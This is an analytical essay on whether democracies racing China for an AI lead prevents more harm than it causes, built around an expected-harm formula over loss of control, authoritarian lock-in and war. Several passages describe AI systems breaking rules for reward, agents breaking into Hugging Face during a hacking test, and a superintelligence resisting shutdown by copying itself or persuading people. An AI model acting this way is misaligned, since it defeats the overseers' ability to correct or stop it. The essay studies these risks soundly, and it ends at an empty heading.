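# Does racing for a democratic AI lead prevent more harm than it causes?

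## The case for a democratic AI lead and the case against racing for it

Supporters of a democratic AI lead argue that the first country to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could gain lasting power over the others, so it should be a democracy. In practice, the argument concerns the United States and China, the two countries leading AI development. Critics mostly accept that the stakes are that high, but they object to the haste because they think a race to be first could end in a war or in machines that nobody can control.

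### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures it against the most competent humans, while other definitions require only human level. Superintelligence is AI far beyond any human. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly, because AI that does research well can help build a successor that does it better. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether or when it will happen. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect AGI within a decade. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

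Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Ordinary training can produce it, because developers reward output that looks right and the system learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what they wanted. Two systems with different goals can also behave alike in training and then differently in use. Rendall and colleagues see evidence that today's systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

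Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system. A system that is switched off will fail at almost any goal, so a superintelligent one would have reason to prevent shutdown, for instance by copying itself to other computers or persuading people to leave it running.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series he wrote after leaving OpenAI, describes in detail how one might come about. He starts with the Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He argues that superintelligent researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one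 to three years could leave the follower as outmatched as Iraq was. He thinks this would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that such a lead would overcome nuclear weapons, and argues that nuclear powers have countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If the leading country could not disarm a nuclear rival, it could not simply dictate terms to it.

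Authoritarian lock-in occurs when an authoritarian regime uses advanced AI to make its rule last indefinitely, at home or worldwide. Dictators have always depended on people who could refuse an order, plot a coup or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner worries that robotic police and soldiers, programmed to obey a single leader, would end that dependence, while AI surveillance with near-perfect lie detection would find dissenters before they could organise.

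### The argument for being ahead

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He expects AI to improve human health almost by its nature, but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. If anything, he thinks it will probably make propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on, much more effective.

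Amodei's "current guess" at how democracies could gain the upper hand is an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as the stick and a share in AI's benefits as the carrot for countries that support it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Amodei hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War, but he says it would be very difficult to achieve.

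Aschenbrenner had reached the same conclusion four months earlier, in a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". He thought the American position was insecure because China could build power stations faster than the United States and could steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.

He also made an argument about safety that has lasted longer than many of his details. If the two countries are nearly tied, each will rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of the other. With a lead of two months, he writes, there would be no margin for safety. With two years, the leader could stop for six months at a dangerous point, or move much of its computing power from building stronger systems to making existing ones trustworthy. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. On this view, being ahead protects against loss of control as well as authoritarian lock-in.

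Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty with China to develop AI slowly would not hold if it were made before the outcome of the race was clear. If a few months' lead could be decisive, a government would gain so much by secretly restarting its programme that neither side could trust the other to comply. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

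His safety argument depends on the leader using its lead to pause. A government or company that is two years ahead doesn't have to stop for six months, and the fear that drove it to get ahead may well keep it from stopping.

### The argument against racing

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, replied to Amodei within the month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), where he treats "scaling quickly" as jargon for racing to build AGI. He argues that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly respond in kind, and both will cut corners on safety. He also argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone has worked out how to control it. He therefore calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

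Tegmark's argument depends most on its second step, because without it he would be describing an ordinary arms race, which a country might reasonably want to win. He supports that step with his research group's experience since 2017, with the observation that most alignment work trains models not to *say* bad things rather than not to *want* them, and with a challenge to anyone to publish a real plan for controlling AGI. His conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a proof. Tegmark notes that advocates of the entente agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over. Unlike him, they expect to keep control of it, so the disagreement is largely about how likely that is.

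Instead of a race, he proposes what he calls "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for it out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could show quantitatively that they could control it. Regulators already require this kind of evidence for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour of use.

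Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026 for scholars of international relations, widen the objection to three dangers. The first is that another country may overtake the United States, since at most one can win a race. The second is war. AI capability is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments can disagree about who is stronger, and one that expects its rival to pull decisively ahead may be tempted to strike first. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the risk. The third is loss of control, which, unlike the others, has no precedent in earlier arms races. Racing leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on it together. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman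 had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race defeats its own purpose.

Unlike the other two dangers, being overtaken is a harm only if it would be bad for China to get there first, which is Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's own premise. The risk of being overtaken is a reason not to start a race that one might lose, but it is also a reason to stay ahead if there is some way to do that without a race.

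Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner directly. They argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in America, and that China might attack before the monopoly was complete. They add that the current US administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, which bears on the doubt about whether a leader would ever use its lead. They concede that officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to go to war over it, and that experts still disagree about how likely a misaligned superintelligence is. They do not estimate the size of any of the three dangers.

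### A lead, a race and a slower rival

Amodei's sentence about the entente conflates a democratic lead, racing, and slowing the rival, though each can occur without the others. A democratic lead is the margin, measured in months of capability, by which AI developers in democracies are ahead of those under authoritarian governments. A country can gain that lead by racing, which means speeding up its own development to be first and accepting less time for safety work. It can also widen the lead by slowing its rival, either by withholding chips or by guarding a laboratory's research so that nobody can copy it.

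Suppose a democratic developer is twelve months ahead. If chip controls delay its rival by six months, the lead grows to eighteen without the developer giving up any testing. The developer could also extend its lead to eighteen months by skipping six months of testing, but it would sacrifice safety. If it later used those six months for safety work, it would end up roughly where it began. Postponing the work helps only if six months of it is worth more on later, stronger systems than on earlier ones. Aschenbrenner evidently thinks so, since he wants the pause to come in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

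A person can therefore want the lead and still refuse to race for it. Much of Aschenbrenner's practical advice is about holding back the rival. He praises the export controls on chips, and his most urgent demand is that American laboratories stop leaking their secrets. Tegmark's argument is mainly against scaling quickly and gives little reason to leave a laboratory unguarded. Pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, is also compatible with a lead for as long as the lead lasts.

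### Where governments and laboratories stand at the end of 2026

The American government talks as if it is in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration has promised to remove regulation that stands in the way of winning. The government has been less consistent about slowing China down. It has loosened its chip controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not fully committed to a race. But chip controls affect China's speed, and a government can sell chips abroad while pressing its own companies to go faster.

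They also find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". The qualification is needed because a secret programme would leave much the same public record. They add that China may feel compelled to race if American talk of a race takes hold.

The two governments have meanwhile begun to talk. ChinaTechNews, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quoted the statements both governments issued after the presidents' meeting in September. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence," President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council called it AI.

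On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that another meeting between Trump and Xi planned for Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they would keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The announced terms do not limit how fast either country develops AI.

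The laboratories take different positions. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called in August 2026 for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Anthropic argued again for a lead in a May 2026 paper. A month later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for binding regulation of his own industry, and he has since written in favour of pacing. Under his June proposal, independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Such a rule would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so Amodei, who proposed the entente, is now prepared to give up some of the lead he wants for the sake of safety.

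None of these papers compares the harms the two sides fear on a common scale. Racing may make authoritarian lock-in less likely, but it may also make loss of control and war more likely. The case for racing depends on whether it prevents more harm than it adds.

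## How to compare the harms on one scale

The closest thing to a common scale so far is a table in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which rates four possible global responses to advanced AI as low, mid or high on each of four dangers. In a halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In a national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development everywhere. In the light-touch response, companies stay mostly free, much as now. In the sabotage response, countries slow one another down by threatening to attack each other's AI projects.

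| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, a halt comes out best however much one minds each danger, because it does at least as well as the other three options in every column. But Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built soon to end in loss of control, and a supporter of racing would dispute their ratings. The most obvious one to dispute is the high rating for lock-in, since the purpose of a national project is to prevent lock-in. (Barnett and Scher reply in effect that the project could itself end in an authoritarian power grab.) If racing lowers the risk of lock-in but raises the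 risk of loss of control, ratings of "high" and "low" aren't enough to decide whether to race, because the answer depends on how far each risk moves and how bad each outcome would be.

### Four options

A democratic government, in practice the American one, has four broad policies to choose from.

A democracy can race for the AI lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes an extreme version, in which the government sends AI chips and top researchers to a compound in the desert to build superintelligence before anyone else. They think this would fail because satellites would find the compound and China would act before the project was finished.

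A leading country can slow down without any other country's consent, which makes this the easiest way to start pacing, but its rival can carry on and overtake it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls this a collective action problem and gives the example of Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

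A democracy can hold its rival back with chip controls and spend part of its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner calls spending the lead this way "cashing in", but he would sprint first, and this policy skips the sprint. The policy works only if the controls slow the rival.

Another option is a verified agreement to slow down, in which each side can check that the other is complying. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium without such checks as toothless, and Aschenbrenner distrusts an early treaty for much the same reason. The most detailed answer to that objection is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, only slow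 it until the world is ready.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post whose author wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the checking would work. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The forecasters estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly training AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, so it is better evidence of what an agreement could look like than of how likely one is.

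An agreement can also break down. The New START treaty on nuclear arms held for more than a decade before Russia and the United States let it lapse in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. The expected harm of an agreement is therefore the average of the harm if it holds and the harm if it collapses, weighted by the probability of each. A collapse might leave the world worse off than if there had been no agreement, because if chips kept improving while AI research stood still, developers could advance very fast once the limits ended. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this objection but doubts that speed is a major cause of the danger. It expects the risk to depend on how much people know about aligning AI, which a long delay should increase.

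### The formula

Leave war aside for a moment. Once advanced AI arrives, the future can go three ways:

- People lose control of AI. The probability is m, and the severity is 1 by definition.
- People keep control, and an authoritarian regime locks itself in. The probability is (1 − m) × k, and the severity is S_k, the severity weight of lock-in.
- People keep control, and no regime locks itself in. The severity is 0.

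Multiplying each probability by its severity and adding the results gives m + (1 − m) × k × S_k. Great-power war has its own probability, w, and its own severity weight, S_w, so the full formula is:

Expected harm = m + (1 − m) × k × S_k + w × S_w

Each of the four options has its own m, k and w. The severity weights are the same for all four, because a war or a permanent dictatorship is equally bad whichever policy led to it.

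The probability m covers loss of control over anyone's AI, so a country that slows down alone still bears the risk from its rival's systems. Similarly, k covers lock-in by any regime, including the American dictatorship that Rendall and colleagues warned of. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think in *The Manhattan Trap* that democratic checks and balances would probably not survive a superintelligence strong enough to dominate other countries. A verified agreement does not reduce k to zero either. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China's leader still runs the country day to day after superintelligence arrives, which leaves room for permanent authoritarian rule within China.

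We multiply k by (1 − m) because nobody can lock in a regime after AI has taken control. Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentration of power as "three successive barriers" that a state must overcome to win the race, so a country that avoids war but loses control of its AI does not win.

A higher probability of loss of control, m, weakens the case for racing because it adds harm directly and also shrinks the benefit of winning. If racing raises m from 10% to 30%, the chance that people are still in charge when the race ends falls from 90% to 70%, and racing can prevent lock-in only in that 70% of cases.

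The formula can also be rearranged to compare racing with any one of the alternatives. With r for racing and a for the alternative, racing does less harm only if:

(1 − m_r) × (k_a − k_r) × S_k > (m_r − m_a) × (1 − k_a × S_k) + (w_r − w_a) × S_w

The left side is the lock-in that racing prevents, which counts only if people keep control. The right side is the extra harm from loss of control and from war. The factor (1 − k_a × S_k) slightly favours racing because some of the futures that AI would take over would have ended in lock-in anyway, and losing those does less harm than losing free ones.

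If AI is almost certain to escape control, the left side shrinks to nearly nothing, and it hardly matters who builds it first. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) reaches the same conclusion without a formula. It compares three strategies under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI will arrive. A Western race for strategic advantage did best when alignment was easy and transformative AI was less than five years away. When alignment was very hard, a global moratorium did best unless transformative AI was a long way off. The ranking assumes that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the strategies, so it shows which way easier or harder alignment should move someone's opinion. A reader who expects racing to cause a war has to account for that separately.

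The formula also has no term for misuse by terrorists, which mattered in Barnett and Scher's table only for the light-touch path. It leaves out the cures and growth that a slower policy would postpone, and the dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. Astral Codex Ten argues that these dangers keep accumulating while the risk from AI falls, so a delay can be too long, but places that point decades away. Leaving out the benefits of advanced AI favours the slower options, especially an agreement meant to last for many years.

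### If a war changed the course of AI

The harm of a war can simply be added to the harm AI causes later if the war would leave the prospects for AI unchanged. But a war between the United States and China might destroy data centres and chip factories, and with them much of the capacity to build advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman think an attack on an AI project could halt it before it produced a decisive advantage.

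To allow for this, call the expected harm from AI without a war A, which is m + (1 − m) × k × S_k, and call the expected harm from AI after a war B. The total becomes:

Expected harm = A + w × (S_w + B − A)

Only the weight on war changes in the formula. If war had no effect on AI, B would equal A and the simple version would be exact. If war ended AI development for good, B would be zero and the weight would fall to S_w − A. If war only delayed AI, B would be somewhere between zero and A, depending on whether people used the extra years to make AI safer. War could also increase the danger, making B larger than A, since governments fighting each other would probably rush and share less safety research. The correction is small as long as war is unlikely, because w multiplies all of it.

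If A is larger than S_w and a war would stop AI for good, the formula makes war the less harmful outcome. The same reasoning makes a preventive attack, such as bombing some data centres, look like the lesser evil. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that no state would try to dominate through AI if it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. But stopping AI for good would be hard, because engineers can rebuild a data centre, and a country that has just been attacked will probably do so quickly.

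### How bad permanent authoritarian rule would be

One way to set the severity S_k is to ask what a future under permanent authoritarian rule would be worth. If a future in which people keep control and no regime is permanent has the value 1, a future after loss of control has the value 0, and the authoritarian future has the value v, then S_k is 1 − v.

Several philosophers of the long-term future put v close to zero. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The second kind need not kill anyone, and a 2002 paper of his lists a repressive totalitarian world regime among its examples. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) likewise counts a dystopia from which humanity can never recover as an existential catastrophe. On this view, most of what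 extinction destroys is the generations and achievements that would have followed, and a regime that never ends can destroy much of that too. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) explains why AI might make such a regime last. Past tyrannies changed when their founders died and their successors wanted something else, but software does not age, and exact copies of it can go on enforcing the same values for as long as civilisation survives.

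But outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. People under a permanent dictatorship would still fall in love, raise children and enjoy their work, and most of them would probably rather live than not. Martin, Bullock and Katzke rank the outcomes by priority, using heuristics they consider compatible with many moral views. Avoiding extinction comes first. Next comes avoiding an authoritarian surveillance state with an unaccountable elite, where most people's lives are still worth living. If the ranking were strict, no reduction in the risk of such a state could justify any increase in the risk of extinction, and S_k would be close to zero. They probably do not mean it that strictly, since they want the list to help with trade-offs, but a ranking doesn't give the ratio of one harm to another.

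Regimes also fall. That is a good reason to doubt that lock-in will happen, but it belongs in k. A dictatorship that collapses after eighty years was never locked in. Lowering S_k as well would count the same hope twice. (The formula then treats eighty years of dictatorship as harmless, which is clearly wrong, though the error is small beside a harm that never ends.)

Permanent authoritarian rule could also be worse than extinction. Martin, Bullock and Katzke put the lock-in of a future with more suffering than flourishing at the top of their list, beside extinction. In such a world, v would be negative and S_k would be greater than 1. A regime with perfect surveillance could survive without being cruel, but nothing would stop it from being cruel, and its victims could not escape or rebel.

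S_k is an average over many possible regimes, some bearable and some hideous, and it also depends on how many people they rule. A Chinese government that made its rule permanent only within China would affect about one person in six, while a world regime would affect everyone. The case for racing is much stronger if k refers mostly to the world regime.

Giving loss of control a value of zero is an assumption. Barnett and Scher think that loss of control would probably lead to human extinction. MacAskill points out that AI systems that took over could build a civilisation of their own, which one might give some value. The more value we give such a future, the worse lock-in is by comparison, so S_k rises.

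### How bad a war would be

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between the 99% war and extinction was much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time.

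Someone who agrees with Parfit will put S_w well below 1, since most great-power wars, even nuclear ones, would leave enough survivors to recover. They will also raise S_k, because permanent rule affects all future generations. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will raise S_w and lower S_k, because by that standard a war that kills a billion people is a large fraction of the worst that could happen, while a dictatorship that leaves nearly everyone alive is much less bad than extinction. Given the same probabilities, people who care most about the far future therefore have more reason to risk a war to prevent lock-in.

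### Better dead than Red

Officials will make this comparison under pressure. In the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the view that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Taken literally, the slogan sets S_k above 1 in the formula, but a large gamble can look reasonable even at a lower S_k. Suppose an official thinks lock-in and loss of control are equally bad, ignores war, and is certain that slowing down means lock-in and that racing prevents it. By the formula, that official should accept any risk of loss of control short of certainty. This result depends mostly on the official's certainty about k, and a less certain official would have to be far more careful.

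Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the risk of losing control of AI with the risk accepted in the Manhattan Project. After Germany's defeat, some of the project's scientists still feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the acceptable probability at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower than that. A 10% risk of losing control would be more than 30,000 times as large as Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues advise staying near his figure. A fixed limit like this makes sense when waiting is safe, as it more or less was once Germany had surrendered. Supporters of racing deny that waiting is safe now, so the limit will not persuade them unless they also come to believe that slowing down carries little risk of lock-in.

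But the official's alternative in the warning is only "lagging behind a rival", which is a much smaller harm than permanent authoritarian rule. A country that comes second may lose markets, influence and pride but still govern itself, particularly if it has nuclear weapons that its rival cannot disarm. The weight S_k applies only if the rival's lead becomes permanent rule, so an official who applies it to every form of defeat will accept far too much risk.

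## How much authoritarian lock-in a democratic lead would prevent

The benefit of racing is the amount by which it lowers k, so the starting level of k matters much less. Someone who thinks lock-in is 60% likely whatever any country does has no reason to race to prevent it. Someone who thinks it is only 10% likely, but that a race would halve the risk, can weigh a reduction of five percentage points against the harms.

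Descriptions of what a dictator could do with AI concern the level. For them to support racing, five more claims have to hold, at least in part:

- Without a special effort by democracies, China would get clearly ahead in AI.
- Being clearly ahead would give it a decisive advantage.
- The regime would use that advantage to make its rule last, and AI would remove what has ended such regimes before.
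- Racing would change who wins.
- The democratic winner would not itself become the dictatorship.

### How far ahead the United States is

Anthropic's paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest recent argument that the United States must work to stay ahead in AI. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies to arrive by 2028, and the paper describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, so American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington has left loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for that gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and army and by selling cheap models and data centres abroad.

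The argument depends on computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that under stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It also cites a forecast that China's Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More computing power allows more experiments, and better models help build their successors, so Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to grow into a lasting lead in AI. It thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

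Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from the controls it recommends, but its estimate of the current gap is modest and similar to other estimates. In May it put American models "at least several months" ahead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that the research organisation Epoch AI finds Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. The ChinaTalk analysis would add about two months to Epoch's figure, because Epoch counts from public release and American laboratories often keep their best models to themselves for months. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

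Other figures make the contest look much closer. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, described China as already ahead on several key indicators. Businessweek also asked seven American and Chinese models to build the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most built a site that worked perfectly, at prices from $4.08 for an Alibaba model to $48.99 for Anthropic's best.

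That is good evidence that Chinese models are cheap, but a task that most models complete perfectly can't show which is strongest. Percentages also depend on which tests go into them. Estimates in months are easier to compare, and they measure time, which is what a democratic lead is supposed to provide.

None of this shows China ahead on the strongest general models. Anthropic warns in announcing its paper that Chinese companies could overtake America, but even in the paper's scenario they only draw close. Anyone who expects China to get clearly ahead therefore needs to explain why the trend would change.

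In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest AI projects more than chips would, and he thought the chips China could already make were good enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, disagrees in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She points out that cheap power helps China run inefficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks. She also doubts that China has an advantage in talent or data. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Laboratories in both countries also train largely on the same internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese.

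China could still overtake the United States if it stole a finished model and used it to start its own intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner feared, or if American developers stopped for a long time while Chinese ones carried on. Otherwise a clear Chinese lead looks unlikely in the next few years. But the existing export controls are already a special effort to prevent one, and Anthropic thinks that without them China would have had everything it needed to match or beat American AI.

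### From better models to domination

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, thinks this skips most of the argument. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he points out that turning a better model into drones also requires people to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the equipment to the battlefield. He also wants to know whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will survive the next model release.

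Bauschard does not think the United States should stop developing AI. He agrees that a specific gap could be dangerous, such as an ability to hack American weapons in a way that American systems could neither detect nor repair. He objects to treating a general lead as if it were already such a gap.

Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence can build the factories too. He thinks robots could multiply so quickly that the leading country's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade at most. But a rival seven months behind could begin the same expansion seven months later. The delay is decisive only if AI improves extremely fast during it, as Aschenbrenner himself says. He considers it plausible that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Whether a lead of the present size would be decisive therefore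 depends mostly on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, and nobody has observed one.

Nuclear weapons would limit what even a very large lead could achieve. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that AI could overcome them. An attacker would have to destroy all of the rival's weapons at once or intercept all that survived. Either would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so he doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also make the attack harder at fairly low cost by using decoys, moving weapons at random, or hiding missile submarines in inland lakes. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a desperate government could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

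Fearon's best example is North Korea. It has a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States, which still cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its weapons programme. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction won by whichever side will run the greater risk, so a weaker state can prevail if it cares more about the issue.

He concedes that AI could help a country defeat an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, or take territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where better targeting might help. His argument would also fail if AI could control people's minds. His conclusion is still a good reason to put the probability of a worldwide Chinese regime well below the probability of a Chinese lead. It also implies limits on what an American lead could achieve, since China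 has nuclear weapons too.

Anthropic expects a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI, and says the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line. A Chinese lead could do a lot of damage in such a contest. If a Chinese laboratory had built Anthropic's Mythos Preview first, for instance, Beijing would have had first use of a system that finds and exploits software flaws by itself. That would be a serious security failure, but k counts only permanent authoritarian rule.

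### What has ended such regimes before

Totalitarian regimes have mostly been short-lived. In a 2005 Econlib preview of his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan called this the best thing one can say about them. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

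AI could reduce the effect of both forces at work in these cases, the founder's death and the regime's dependence on other people. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by AI could preserve a detailed set of goals without losing any information, and could probably pursue them for millions of years. Their argument is about what would be possible for an institution that could also defend itself against outside threats, so it does not show that a regime with a lead in AI would last that long.

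Anthropic agrees with Aschenbrenner that powerful AI may replace the people who carry out surveillance and repression. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that officers could not manage alone. Xinjiang shows that the Chinese government wants this kind of control, but not that it could do without its officers, who still run the system and could in principle refuse.

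The regime would need AI that obeyed it reliably. Bauschard objects that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control but assumes that Chinese AI would obey the state. In the formula, m already covers the cases where it would not. Because k applies only when people keep control, it should be higher than if we had no idea whether AI would obey, since the techniques that keep AI from taking over would also make a loyal robot police force possible.

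Even so, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists several obstacles to permanent world rule. A regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then get rid of outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. AI seems likely to help a regime most with suppressing resistance at home. Outside competition is harder to remove, for the reasons Fearon gives.

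Published probabilities of lock-in are scarce. Caplan, quoting the finished chapter on Econlib (2008), guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more. He said the estimate involved a good deal of guesswork. It also covers every possible cause over ten centuries and long predates today's AI, so it isn't a direct estimate of k. Still, a k of this size would limit the benefit of racing. This example assumes that lock-in is as bad as loss of control, that racing would eliminate the 5% risk entirely, and that war plays no part. If the risk of losing control were 10% without a race, racing would be worthwhile only if it raised that risk to no more than about 14.5%. Someone who thinks AI removes most of the obstacles to lock-in would start from a much higher figure than Caplan's and could accept a larger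 increase.

Caplan also warned that a world government set up to handle global catastrophic risks could lead to totalitarianism. This counts against a far-reaching global agreement on AI, and equally against a victory that leaves one country in charge of all the others.

The Communist Party could achieve permanent rule inside China without a decisive advantage over anyone. It would need good enough AI, which it could have while trailing the United States by a year or two. In Anthropic's better scenario, China gets the AI capabilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, which would delay automated repression without preventing it. Aschenbrenner's plan includes a promise not to interfere in China once America has won. A democratic lead might slow the spread of surveillance technology to other autocracies, as Anthropic hopes, but most of the lock-in it could prevent is one regime's rule over other countries.

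### What racing adds to the lead

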